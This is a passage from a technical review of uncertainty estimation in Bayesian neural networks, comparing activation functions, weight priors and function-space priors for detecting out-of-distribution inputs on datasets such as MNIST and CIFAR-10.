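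Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra variance has little effect near the data. They therefore also apply the cubic kernel to the activations in the network's hidden layers, where an OOD image may lie farther from the training images than it does in pixel space. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate averaged over five OOD datasets fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Tuning the extra variance on noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2%, but made the predicted probabilities on ordinary test images somewhat less accurate. This improvement depends on the features the network has learned, and the theorem about infinite distance does not explain it.

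### How the score changes the ranking

In the example with mean 2r and standard deviation r, posterior disagreement about the logit, σ(f*), equals r and grows without limit, so a detector based on σ(f*) rates inputs as more novel the farther they are from the training data. A detector that uses the same distribution over networks but flags low confidence ranks the inputs in the opposite order, because confidence rises from 0.84 at r = 1 toward 0.96 as r grows.

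Mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree about the label, also levels off. Far from the training data, each network is nearly certain, so almost all the predictive entropy comes from this disagreement. Calculated from the exact shares of networks favoring each class, the mutual information tends to 0.16 bits when the standard deviation is 1 per unit of distance and to 0.89 bits when it is 4.

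Ulmer and Cinà prove a general result for any finite set of ReLU networks that meets their condition. As one input coordinate grows, the maximum class probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the predictive entropy and the mutual information approach fixed values. They conclude that these scores can't reliably detect OOD inputs. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because the fixed values can indicate high uncertainty. This happens in a two-class ensemble when half the networks give one class a probability approaching 1 and the other half do the same for the other class.

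Their experiments show some of this variation. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, mutual information was lowest around the training data. Large areas of constant uncertainty were also less apparent in an ensemble whose members were trained to differ.

### Uncertainty in the tails of two-dimensional data

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested classifiers on artificial data with known class probabilities. In each of their two main datasets, two overlapping classes surround the origin, and one is more spread out than the other. They compared four neural-network methods with two Bayesian models that do not use neural networks (a GP classifier and a mixture model that estimates the density of the data). The network methods were an ensemble, a second ensemble with a modified training loss, a network with Monte Carlo dropout (which randomly switches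 off units during prediction) and an evidential network, which outputs an uncertainty estimate directly.

All six methods gave fairly accurate probabilities where training data were plentiful. In the sparse tails, beyond a distance of 20 or 30 depending on the dataset, uncertainty stayed flat or fell for the neural networks and rose for the other two models. Grefsrud and colleagues measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the class probability, which can be low even when the logits differ widely. At distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000, most of the ReLU networks gave one class a probability near 1, with almost no uncertainty, while the GP classifier gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty.

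The networks' confidence about the label may have been justified. In the second dataset, the true probability of the more spread-out class is 0.95 at a distance of 20 and within about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 at a distance of 80. The networks' probabilities in the tail of this dataset matched the true ones almost perfectly, but their low uncertainty would still be useless for detecting novel inputs.

A third dataset gives clearer evidence of overconfidence. Both classes had the same distribution, so the correct probability is 0.5 everywhere, but far from the data the probabilities from the ensembles and the dropout network varied greatly with direction and training settings. The evidential network could produce probabilities of 0.5, but its uncertainty was close to zero. The GP classifier's uncertainty about its 0.5 predictions also fell almost to zero everywhere as the dataset grew, because tuning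 drove its prior variance toward zero.

Grefsrud and colleagues did not test Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or Laplace approximations, so the low uncertainty could come partly from the approximate methods they used. They also warn against generalizing beyond their three datasets. When they replaced ReLU with tanh, the ensembles and the evidential network sometimes became more uncertain far from the data without losing accuracy, but the effect varied with the dataset and the amount of training data.

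## Activation functions that make a network's prior depend on distance

In a very wide network with one hidden layer, the activation function affects uncertainty through the kernel. If a random hidden unit's responses to distant inputs are unrelated, the kernel falls with distance, much as the squared-exponential kernel does. A few activation functions nearly achieve this with ordinary Gaussian weights.

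### Cosine units

Let each hidden unit output cos(u · x + a), where the d coordinates of u have variance σ_w²/d and the bias a has variance σ_b². The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their arguments plus half the cosine of the sum. The bias cancels in the difference and doubles in the sum. Since the average of cos Z is exp(−Var(Z)/2) for a zero-mean Gaussian Z, the kernel is

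k(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) [exp(−σ_w²‖x − x'‖²/2d) + exp(−σ_w²‖x + x'‖²/2d − 2σ_b²)]

Pearce, Tsuchida and colleagues (2019) derived this kernel in *Expressive Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks* while looking for networks that produce periodic functions. Networks of cosine units do not produce them, because each unit repeats at its own random frequency. The paper's printed formula has +2σ_b² in the last exponent, which must be an error because it would make the average of a squared cosine exceed 1 at the origin.

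The first exponential is a squared-exponential kernel with length scale √d/σ_w. The full kernel would match it exactly only if the other two terms vanished. Because of the constant σ_b², which comes from the output bias, a label anywhere reduces uncertainty a little everywhere. The last term depends on x + x', so for opposite inputs it stays at exp(−2σ_b²) however far they are from the origin. D'Angelo and Henning say that this term vanishes quickly when σ_b² is large or when inputs have moderate norm, but the claim about moderate norm is not quite right, since it fails for opposite inputs. Their two clusters are centered on opposite points, but with σ_b² = 1 the term is only 0.14 there, so it does little harm.

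With ten labels at each cluster center and D'Angelo and Henning's settings, the posterior variance is about 0.002 at the centers, 0.67 midway between them and 0.72 very far away. With a ReLU network, the variance at the midpoint is only 0.35.

### Radial-basis units

A radial basis function (RBF) network has units of the form exp(−‖x − μ‖²/2σ_g²), each of which responds only near its own center μ. If the centers are Gaussian with variance σ_μ² in each coordinate, the kernel is

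k(x, x') = σ_b² + A exp(−‖x‖²/2σ_m²) exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2σ_s²) exp(−‖x'‖²/2σ_m²)

where A = σ_w² (1 + 2σ_μ²/σ_g²)^(−d/2), σ_m² = 2σ_μ² + σ_g² and σ_s² = 2σ_g² + σ_g⁴/σ_μ².

The middle exponential is the squared-exponential kernel. The full kernel matches it closely only when the outer two exponentials are close to 1, which requires the norms of both inputs to be small compared with σ_m. Farther from the origin there are few centers, so hardly any unit responds and every network in the prior outputs little more than its bias. The prior therefore has little uncertainty there, so the uncertainty fades whatever the data.

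In a network with two input coordinates, σ_g = 1, σ_μ = 3 and no output bias, the prior variance falls with distance from the origin. If the output weights are scaled so that the variance is 1 at the origin, it is 0.62 at a distance of 3, 0.15 at 6 and 0.014 at 9. A training input at the origin has a posterior variance of 0.02 with the usual noise, so a detector would rate any input more than about 8.6 units from the origin as less likely to be out-of-distribution than the training input.

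Spreading out the centers moves this problem farther out, but it also shrinks A, because fewer units cover each input. The output weights have to be larger to compensate, and D'Angelo and Henning set σ_w² to 200 for RBF networks instead of their usual 1. Compensating gets much harder as the input dimension grows. If σ_μ = σ_g, the factor multiplying σ_w² is 1/3 in two dimensions and about 10⁻¹⁸⁷ in 784.

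### Clusters and rings

On the two-cluster regression problem, the infinitely wide cosine network's uncertainty looked the same as the squared-exponential kernel's. The RBF network's uncertainty was also high between the clusters but decreased toward the edges of the plot. Finite-width networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) behaved similarly.

In the classification version, D'Angelo and Henning used 100 hidden units in the cosine network and 500 in the radial one. If they kept the step size they report for networks of width 100, the sampler could move the cosine network's output weights across their whole prior range but its hidden biases across only part of theirs. That run may mostly show how a network behaves when its hidden units are random and barely change.

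The RBF network also did well on the two rings, but D'Angelo and Henning don't discuss the cosine network on that dataset. The cosine network's kernel suggests that it should be uncertain at least at the center. With 25 training points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 3.5, the variance is 0.60 at the origin and at most 0.02 at the training points.

### Working backward from a kernel

Cosine and radial-basis units happen to give convenient kernels. In *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020) instead started from the Matérn family of kernels and looked for activation functions that produce them.

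Suppose there is one input coordinate, each unit outputs h(x + a), and the biases a are spread evenly over the whole line. The covariance is then the integral of h(x + a) h(x' + a) over a, which depends only on x − x'. The Fourier transform of such a kernel is its spectral density, which describes how much of the function's variance lies at each frequency. Here it equals the squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of h, so finding h amounts to taking a kind of square root of the spectral density. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and length scale ℓ, the density factorizes:

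S(ω) ∝ (λ² + ω²)^(−(ν + 1/2)) = (λ + iω)^(−(ν + 1/2)) (λ − iω)^(−(ν + 1/2)), with λ = √(2ν)/ℓ

Transforming one factor back gives h(z) ∝ z^(ν − 1/2) e^(−λz) for positive z, and zero otherwise. With ν = 3/2, the function rises from zero like a ReLU, peaks at z = ℓ/√3 and then decays.

However, no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite line. With Gaussian biases, the kernel is approximately stationary only near the origin, and the prior variance decays farther out, as it does in an RBF network. Meronen and colleagues describe this decay with the same Gaussian factors, where σ_m² = 2σ_b² + ℓ². Those factors can't be exact at large distances because the units decay only exponentially, but the variance still tends to zero.

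### Periodic units and the weight prior

A periodic activation function avoids this problem because its biases need to be uniform over only one cycle. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, used h(z) = √2 sin z with biases uniform between −π and π. The product of two such sines is the cosine of the difference of their arguments minus the cosine of the sum. The sum contains twice the bias, so its cosine averages to exactly zero. With the output weights scaled to give unit variance and no output bias, this leaves

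k(x, x') = ∫ p(w) cos(w(x − x')) dw

The prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the input weights' density p(w) is the spectral density of the kernel divided by 2π. Each input weight is the frequency of its unit, so the weight prior determines how much of each frequency the random functions contain. Gaussian weights with standard deviation s give a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1/s. Student-t weights with 2ν degrees of freedom give the Matérn kernel, because their heavy tails add the high frequencies that make functions rough. By Bochner's theorem, every continuous stationary kernel has such a spectral representation, so this method covers all of them. Triangle waves and a periodic version of ReLU also work, but only approximately.

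A stationary prior is not enough for good out-of-distribution detection. If every weight is 1 or −1, the kernel is cos(x − x'), as in the earlier example, and the covariance keeps oscillating however far apart the inputs are. With a continuous density over weights, the covariance tends to zero because cosines of different frequencies cancel out at large distances.

Finite width matters more here than the infinite-width limit suggests. If the hidden weights are fixed and only the H output weights vary, enough well-placed labels determine all H of them. Any remaining disagreement between networks drawn from the posterior must then come from uncertainty about the frequencies and biases. This is consistent with the experiments of Meronen and colleagues, in which two approximate methods often estimated the uncertainty over the biases badly, so the networks needed many hidden units. With HMC, 30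 units were enough for a two-dimensional classifier to become uncertain away from its data, much like the corresponding Gaussian process.

### Image experiments with the new units

In the 2020 experiment, Meronen and colleagues trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (plane, car, bird, cat and deer) and tested on all ten. They kept a pre-trained image network frozen, added a layer of 512 units, and varied only that layer's activation function. They approximated the posterior with Monte Carlo dropout. Accuracy on the five training classes was about 97% with every activation discussed here.

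The loss used to score confidence on the unknown classes is zero when all five classes are equally probable. It was 0.75 for the Matérn units with ν = 5/2 (a typical confidence of about 62%), 0.80 for radial-basis units (64%), 1.62 for sine units (84%) and 2.73 for error-function units (95%). The ReLU network's loss was infinite. A single image with a confidence that rounds to 1 is enough to cause that, but the spread of the network's outputs also barely separated known from unknown classes.

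This test is less convincing because the frozen weights came from a public collection of CIFAR-10 classifiers, which had probably been trained on all ten classes. If so, the features already distinguished ships and frogs from the known classes, an advantage a real detector would not have.

The 2021 experiment used all ten CIFAR-10 classes for training, with SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 other classes) as OOD inputs. Inference used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights reached near the end of training. The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection based on the variance of the predictions.

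| Units in the added layer | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.974 | 0.961 |
| Locally stationary, squared-exponential | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Locally stationary, Matérn (ν = 3/2) | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| Globally stationary, squared-exponential | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| Globally stationary, Matérn (ν = 3/2) | 0.965 | 0.981 |

All four alternatives beat ReLU on SVHN, but the globally stationary ones did worse than ReLU on CIFAR-100. Meronen and colleagues put less weight on CIFAR-100 because its images resemble the training set, and they stress that CIFAR-100 scored as more novel than SVHN only with ReLU. Still, the table gives little reason to prefer global stationarity to local stationarity. Inputs to the added layer may rarely be far enough out for the fading to matter.

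It is also unclear how much these units' benefits depend on Bayesian inference. In a separate test on rotated handwritten digits, networks with stationary units were less overconfident than ReLU networks, although their average confidence stayed at about 0.55 or higher even when accuracy fell below 0.2. The MAP estimate, which is a single network, gave almost identical results to a Laplace approximation, so the improvement in that test came mainly from the units rather than from Bayesian inference.

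### Learning and combining activation functions

Deriving an activation function by hand works for only some kernels. In *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024) learn the activation function, which they represent as a tiny network, usually with five hidden units. At each step, they sample functions from the Bayesian neural network's prior and from the target Gaussian process at random inputs. They measure the gap between the two distributions with a Wasserstein distance, which has a closed formula for Gaussians. Gradient descent then adjusts the activation function and the variances of the weight prior, without using any labels.

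Learning the activation function gave a good match only when the weight variances were learned too. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) reports this for both one-dimensional and sixteen-dimensional inputs.

The network's prior reliably matches the target only where the random inputs fall. After training on inputs between −3 and 3, it drifted away from the target outside that range, where OOD detection depends on the match. Sendera and colleagues fixed this with a learned sum of sines and cosines, and the match then held under large shifts of the input range. They describe this as stationarity by design, but their evidence for the fix is empirical. The exact result for sine units requires biases distributed uniformly over a full cycle, and they use Gaussian biases.

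The inference method made a large difference in their comparison with the 2020 Matérn activation. They measured how far a network's average predictions were from the target Gaussian process's on a two-dimensional classification problem. The Matérn network's gap was 0.24 with its original dropout code and 0.07 with HMC and width-scaled Gaussian weights. A learned activation function reduced the gap to 0.03. Dropout results, including those on CIFAR-10, are therefore weak evidence about the exact posterior under the Matérn activation.

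Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, say there is still no general procedure for finding tailor-made activation functions. They leave the activation function unchanged and design a joint prior over all the weights to approximate a chosen Gaussian process. Their construction requires the integral of the prior variance over the input domain to be finite. A stationary kernel has the same variance everywhere, so the domain must be bounded, and the approximation is not guaranteed to hold outside it.

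A network can also combine ReLU units with units that have other activation functions. Pearce and colleagues show that adding the outputs of two independent wide networks adds their kernels, and *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* builds a mixed kernel this way. The sum is useful for OOD detection because its posterior variance at any input is at least as large as that of either part trained alone on the same inputs. This holds because knowing one part exactly would still leave the uncertainty about the other.

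In the earlier example with a single label at t, a bias-free ReLU network had a variance of only 0.18 at 3t, farther along the same ray. Adding a function with a squared-exponential kernel to the network raises the variance at 3t to 5.1, while the variance at t stays at 0.02. The increase is this large because the label fixes only the sum of the two functions at t. A drawback is that the model also becomes more uncertain about new in-distribution inputs.

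### Distance between learned features

All these constructions make uncertainty depend on Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of novelty for raw images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart and used images of clothing as OOD inputs. The ReLU kernel had an average AUROC of 0.995. With the cosine kernel, detection got worse as they made the prior more local. Raising σ_w² from 1 to 10 to 100 shortened the kernel's length scale from 28 to about 9 and then 3, and its average AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.988 and then 0.973.

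One response is to measure distance between learned features. A network φ maps an image x to a feature vector φ(x), which is the input to a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel. SNGP (Liu et al., 2020) is the best-known early example. It approximates the Gaussian process with random Fourier features, a layer of cosine units with fixed random weights and biases drawn from a uniform distribution. Only the last layer is Bayesian, so a prediction needs one pass through the network.

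This works only if φ keeps novel inputs apart from familiar ones. Training optimizes φ to separate the known classes, and φ may discard other information that distinguishes an unfamiliar image. If φ(x*) equals the features of a training image, the posterior variance at x* equals the variance at that image, whatever the kernel. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse. The near-chance detection of dogs that Li and colleagues reported looks like an example, because they scored images by distance in feature space.

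The proposed remedy is to bound how much φ can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁ ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x'‖

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps φ smooth enough to generalize. Building φ from residual layers, which compute x + g(x), can provide both bounds. If g changes distances by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, the layer changes them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* reports that its method, DUE, beat every other single-pass method in its comparison at telling SVHN from CIFAR-10.

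The guarantee is weak for deep networks. With c = 0.9 and ten layers, φ may shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. The guarantee also can't hold for all images if φ compresses 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, since no continuous map into fewer dimensions keeps every pair of inputs distinct.

Even when the bounds are tight, they tie feature distance to pixel distance, which learned features were meant to replace. A camera shift that changes many pixels must also change the features, while a novel object that changes few pixels may barely change them. Sendera and colleagues suggest replacing SNGP's last layer with their learned activation functions, which would allow a wider choice of kernels, but a more flexible kernel cannot recover a difference that φ has removed.

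## How the prior on the weights shapes uncertainty away from the data

The function prior depends on the weight prior as well as the architecture, so changing the weight prior can greatly change a network's uncertainty on OOD inputs, even if its layers and activation functions stay the same. The simplest such change is to widen or narrow the weight prior.

### Scaling the prior with width

D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to fit the same network to a function of one variable under two Gaussian weight priors, one width-scaled and the other with variance σ_w² at any width. The 20 training inputs lay in three short intervals with wide gaps between them. The network fit the data well under both priors, but the plotted uncertainty away from the data differed enormously.

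For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units and σ_w² = σ_b² = 1, the prior variance at x is 1 + (1 + x²)/2 with width scaling and 1 + 100(1 + x²)/2 without it. At x = 4.5, in the middle of one of the gaps, the prior standard deviation is 3.4 with scaling and 33 without. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the variances would differ by a factor of about 10,000. Under either prior, the labels keep the posterior variance at a training input to roughly the noise variance or less, so it is hard to tell from the fit near the data which prior was used.

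The wider prior can also change which inputs look novel. In the earlier example with training points at (3.5, 0) and (8.5, 0), the posterior variance halfway between them was 0.012, lower than at the training points. About 0.010 of this came from label noise and 0.002 from possible bends in the function. If the variance of the output weights is 100 times as large, the contribution from bends rises to 0.19. The total is then 0.20, ten times the variance at the training points, so a detector would correctly rank the gap as more novel than the training points.

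However, the wider prior implies typical outputs of around ±30 at the halfway point, which is strange if the labels are of size 1. It also makes the network less certain about new in-distribution inputs that fall between training points. Some failures remain no matter how wide the prior is. For example, one label still nearly determines a bias-free ReLU network's outputs along the whole ray from the origin through the labeled input.

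The sampler may account for part of the difference in the plots. At width 100, its short steps can cover a width-scaled prior with standard deviation 0.1, but not an unscaled prior with standard deviation 1.

### Weights that the training data never test

In MNIST, some pixels near the border are black in every training image. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove a lemma about the weights attached to such pixels. A first-layer unit receives the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. If pixel i is always zero, its weight wᵢ disappears from the likelihood. If the prior also makes wᵢ independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

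p(wᵢ, w_rest | D) = p(wᵢ) p(w_rest | D)

So the posterior for wᵢ is the same as its prior, however many training images there are. A MAP estimate instead sets wᵢ to the mode of its prior, which is zero for the usual zero-mean Gaussian.

When noise makes a formerly black pixel nonzero at test time, each network drawn from the posterior multiplies the new value by its own random weight, whereas the MAP network multiplies it by zero. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 1/100 per weight on MNIST. With this prior, if fifty such pixels each take the value 1, they add a random amount with standard deviation √(50 × 0.01), or about 0.71, to the input of every first-layer unit in a sampled network.

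Black pixels are a special case of a more general result. If a weighted sum of the pixels has the same value in every training image, the matching combination of weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, each first-layer filter covers only a small patch, so only dependencies among the pixels within a patch matter.

To test this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues examined the principal components of the MNIST images, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the low-variance components, the HMC samples of the first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 lowest-variance components greatly reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 highest-variance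 components.

Networks sampled with HMC can lose much more accuracy on corrupted images than the MAP estimate does. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer network sampled with HMC classified 44% correctly, against 69% for the MAP estimate, although HMC was more than five percentage points better on ordinary test images. With a fully connected network on MNIST, strong Gaussian noise reduced HMC's accuracy from 98.2% to 43.2% and the MAP estimate's from 98.5% to 70.6%.

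Izmailov and colleagues also tried priors with other shapes, such as Laplace and Student-t. Some helped with particular corruptions, but none closed the gap overall. This is unsurprising because the lemma holds for any prior under which the untested weight is independent of the rest.

Approximate inference can avoid the problem because it represents the posterior inaccurately. The members of a deep ensemble are approximate MAP estimates, so they all have small weights in directions that the training data do not constrain. Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight can reproduce the prior on the weights of a single black pixel, but not on a combination of weights that should vary independently of the others. On the noisy MNIST images, variational inference scored 62.5%, well above HMC.

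### The effect of untested weights on detection

The experiments of Izmailov and colleagues concern predictions, so the consequences for OOD detection are an inference. If a pixel was black in every training image, the training data did not constrain the weight on that pixel, and posterior samples disagree about an image in which it is lit. Such an image lies outside the support of the training images, and a detector needs this disagreement to flag it.

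In linear regression, the prior can raise uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs without changing the average prediction. Let f(x) = w · x, with prior variance 0.01 for each weight and noise variance 0.02. Changing fifty pixels that were 0 (black) in every training image to 1 raises the posterior variance of f(x) by 0.5, while the variance at a training input is at most 0.02. The average prediction stays the same because the weights on those pixels keep their prior mean of zero.

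In a ReLU network, the random weights also change a unit's average output. If the unit's other inputs sum to −1, it is inactive and outputs zero. Adding a random term with standard deviation 2 makes the unit active in some sampled networks and inactive in others, which raises its average output to 0.40. Later layers receive this shifted signal, so the averaged prediction can become wrong even though the random weights are symmetric around zero.

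The same mechanism can operate inside the network. If a hidden unit is inactive on every training input, its outgoing weights keep their prior distribution. A novel input that activates the unit then adds a random amount to the input of each unit in the next layer. If the hidden unit outputs 1 and its layer has 100 units, this amount has variance 0.01 under a width-scaled prior with σ_w² = 1, and variance 1 without the scaling. The scale of the weight prior therefore determines how easy such an input is to detect.

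But many novel inputs differ from the training data only along directions in which the training data also vary. For example, a letter centered and drawn in white strokes like an MNIST digit may leave all the border pixels black. The lemma gives no reason to expect extra disagreement for such an input.

With little data, the extra disagreement also appears on familiar inputs. A first-layer unit has 784 weights and a bias, and 50 MNIST images can constrain at most 50 of the 785 directions in that parameter space. A new digit will have some component in the remaining directions, so random weights affect it too. With 50 training images, Izmailov and colleagues measured 53.4% accuracy for HMC and 66.4% for the MAP estimate. With 1,000 images, the two were practically equal.

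Izmailov and colleagues reject the view that BNNs need only detect shifted images and can leave prediction to something else. They argue that a good representation of uncertainty should not indicate near-total ignorance about an image that is only slightly corrupted and still easy to recognize. They also note that deep ensembles improve on a MAP estimate at both detection and prediction. This is a strong objection for deployment. But if OOD is defined by p(x), a recognizable image can still be OOD, and high uncertainty about it is then not an error.

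Random output doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. On images with the strongest pixelation and impulse noise, a smaller BNN had a worse log-likelihood and a worse calibration error than the MAP estimate. Calibration error measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, so both underconfidence and overconfidence raise it. The result is a reason to be cautious about these probabilities, but it doesn't measure how well they would rank corrupted images against clean ones.

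### A prior based on the covariance of the inputs

To improve predictions under covariate shift, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov for the weights of the first layer:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, or of image patches for convolutional layers, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive constant. Along a principal component with variance v, the prior variance of the weights is αv + ε. If the training images do not vary in some direction, the weights in that direction have a prior variance of only ε. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

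With the EmpCov prior, a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 became competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted images, with especially clear gains for noise. The prior did little on its own for a convolutional network on MNIST, and it does not protect against every shift. When Izmailov and colleagues added pixels that revealed the class to the training images and removed them at test time, the fully connected network scored 87.0% with EmpCov and 90.8% with the ordinary Gaussian. The added pixels varied a lot across the training images, so EmpCov allowed large weights on them.

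EmpCov suppresses the disagreement that untested weights produce, which detection relies on. If ε is 0.0001, fifty newly lit pixels add a random amount with standard deviation 0.07 to each first-layer unit, a tenth of the earlier value. The networks agree more because the prior now encodes the assumption that directions absent from the training images are irrelevant to the label. This assumption is sensible for sensor noise but unhelpful if the new pixels belong to an unfamiliar object.

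Deep ensembles involve a similar choice about whether to penalize squared weights. Weights attached to pixels that are black in every training image receive no gradient from the labels, and mainly the penalty pushes them toward zero. Without it, they stay at their random starting values, so ensemble members would disagree on inputs where those pixels are bright.

### Starting from a function prior

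Adjusting variances one layer at a time shapes the function prior only indirectly. Several methods instead start from a Gaussian process with known behavior, such as one with a squared-exponential kernel, and try to make the network's prior match it. Unlike methods that learn an activation function to match a kernel, they don't have to change the architecture.

The ridgelet prior of Matsubara, Oates and Briol correlates the weights so that the network's function resembles a draw from a target process. It derives the weight distribution from an integral formula that writes a function as a weighted combination of hidden units. Alberts and Bilionis note that evaluating the prior density takes time proportional to the cube of the layer width. The error bound also contains a term of order D^(−1/d), where D is the number of points used to approximate the integral and d is the input dimension. Ignoring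 constants, reducing this term to 0.01 requires 100 points in one dimension and 10²⁰ in ten.

*FSP-LAPLACE* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) imposes the Gaussian process during training and then applies a Laplace approximation around the trained weights. For regression with noise variance s², the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a Gaussian process with mean function μ and kernel k.

2. At each training step, draw a fresh set of unlabeled inputs C, called context points. Add to the usual loss the penalty

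   ½ (f(C) − μ(C))ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ (f(C) − μ(C))

   where K(C, C) contains the kernel values among the context points. Up to a constant, this is the negative log density that the Gaussian process gives to the network's outputs at C.

3. After training, approximate the network as linear in its weights near the solution w̃. Write J(x) for the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights.

4. Using a large new set of context points, compute the inverse covariance of the weights:

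   Λ = J(C)ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ J(C) + Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀ J(xᵢ)/s²

   The first term comes from the function prior and the second from the training inputs.

5. Invert Λ within the directions that the context points constrain, and use J(x*) Λ⁻¹ J(x*)ᵀ as the variance at a test input. To correct numerical errors, drop directions until no variance at a context point exceeds its prior value.

Suppose μ is zero, the kernel is squared-exponential with length scale 1, and two context points lie one unit apart. The penalty is 0.62 if the outputs are 1 and 1, and 2.54 if they are 1 and −1. The penalty therefore encourages the kernel's smoothness without specifying which hidden units should produce it.

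If a pixel is zero at every context point and every training point, the gradient with respect to its weights is zero at all of them. The final inversion then gives those weights no variance, so turning the pixel on in an OOD input adds none of the disagreement that the lemma of Izmailov and colleagues describes. More generally, the computed variance is zero at any test input whose gradient is perpendicular to the gradients at all the context points, even though the target Gaussian process may have a large variance there.

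The Mercer prior of Alberts and Bilionis, published in 2025, defines a density on the weights themselves. It breaks the network's function into components, the eigenfunctions φₙ of the chosen kernel on a domain Ω. Each has an eigenvalue λₙ, which is its variance under the Gaussian process. The prior is

p(w) ∝ exp(−½ Σₙ ⟨f, φₙ⟩²/λₙ)

where ⟨f, φₙ⟩ is the integral of f(x)φₙ(x) over Ω. Components with small eigenvalues carry a heavy penalty. For the kernel min(x, x') − xx' on the interval from 0 to 1, for instance, φₙ(x) = √2 sin(nπx) and λₙ = 1/(n²π²). A network that computes sin(πx) has an exponent of −2.5, and one that computes sin(5πx) has an exponent of −62, so the prior strongly favors the slower wave.

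A sampler based on noisy gradients can estimate this sum from a few random inputs and a few random values of n, so it avoids inverting a large matrix, and the computation per step grows only linearly with the number of weights. Uncertainty follows distance to the training data most clearly with the squared-exponential kernel, but Alberts and Bilionis could not approximate this kernel well because the calculation became unstable after about 100 eigenfunctions.

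### The limits of the matching region

All three constructions control the function on a chosen domain or set of inputs. The Mercer density integrates over Ω, so two networks that agree throughout Ω have the same density however much they differ elsewhere. FSP-Laplace evaluates its penalty only at context points. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate the same limit for the ridgelet prior by comparing samples from a tanh network of 3,000 units with draws from the target process, both inside and outside the matching region.

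Far from the origin, outside the region where the weight prior was matched to the squared-exponential target, each sampled function flattens out because tanh units saturate, much as erf units do. Observing a label there would remove most of the uncertainty farther out in the same direction, which would not happen under the target. A different weight prior can delay the flattening but can't prevent it at a fixed finite width.

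With one or two input variables, we can choose a large region and cover it densely with points. This doesn't work for images, because points drawn uniformly from the space of 784-pixel images look like static, and two of them are typically about 11 units apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A network that behaves correctly on static may not do so on a photograph of a shoe. That depends on how the network generalizes, which the function prior was supposed to control.

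Cinquin and colleagues advise choosing context points that cover the inputs on which someone might plausibly use the model. This is reasonable when a user knows the range of future conditions, as in many scientific problems. But an OOD detector must also handle inputs nobody anticipated. D'Angelo and Henning compare choosing a matching region to training on OOD examples. They see no intrinsic connection between Bayesian inference and OOD detection, so they do not regard this as a defect of the methods.

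### Auxiliary images as context points

A possible reply is that the context points only need to be varied enough for the network to generalize from them. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence for this. Its method fits a Gaussian distribution over the weights by rewarding accurate predictions and penalizing divergence between the distribution over functions given by the fitted weights and the one given by the prior. This divergence is defined over all finite sets of inputs. The method makes it computable by approximating the network as linear in its weights and taking the largest divergence among a few sets of context points.

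The priors had high uncertainty at the context points, so this penalty discourages the fitted networks from making the same predictions there. One kind of context set contained monochrome images derived from the training data. The other contained real images from a related dataset. For a clothing classifier, this was KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, and for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it was CIFAR-100. The OOD test sets were other datasets, including NotMNIST, a collection of letters. The table gives AUROCs.

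| Training data and OOD data | MAP | Deep ensemble | Monochrome context | Related-image context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.870 | 0.892 | 0.962 | 0.998 |
| FashionMNIST, NotMNIST | 0.749 | 0.832 | 0.950 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.948 | 0.981 |

The results for clothing only partly support the reply, because KMNIST and MNIST both consist of handwritten strokes on a plain background. CIFAR-100 photographs and SVHN house numbers have less in common, so the rise from 0.947 to 0.981 is better evidence that a network can generalize from one kind of OOD image to another. But a deep ensemble reached 0.980 with no context images, and an ensemble of function-space networks reached 0.992 with only monochrome ones.

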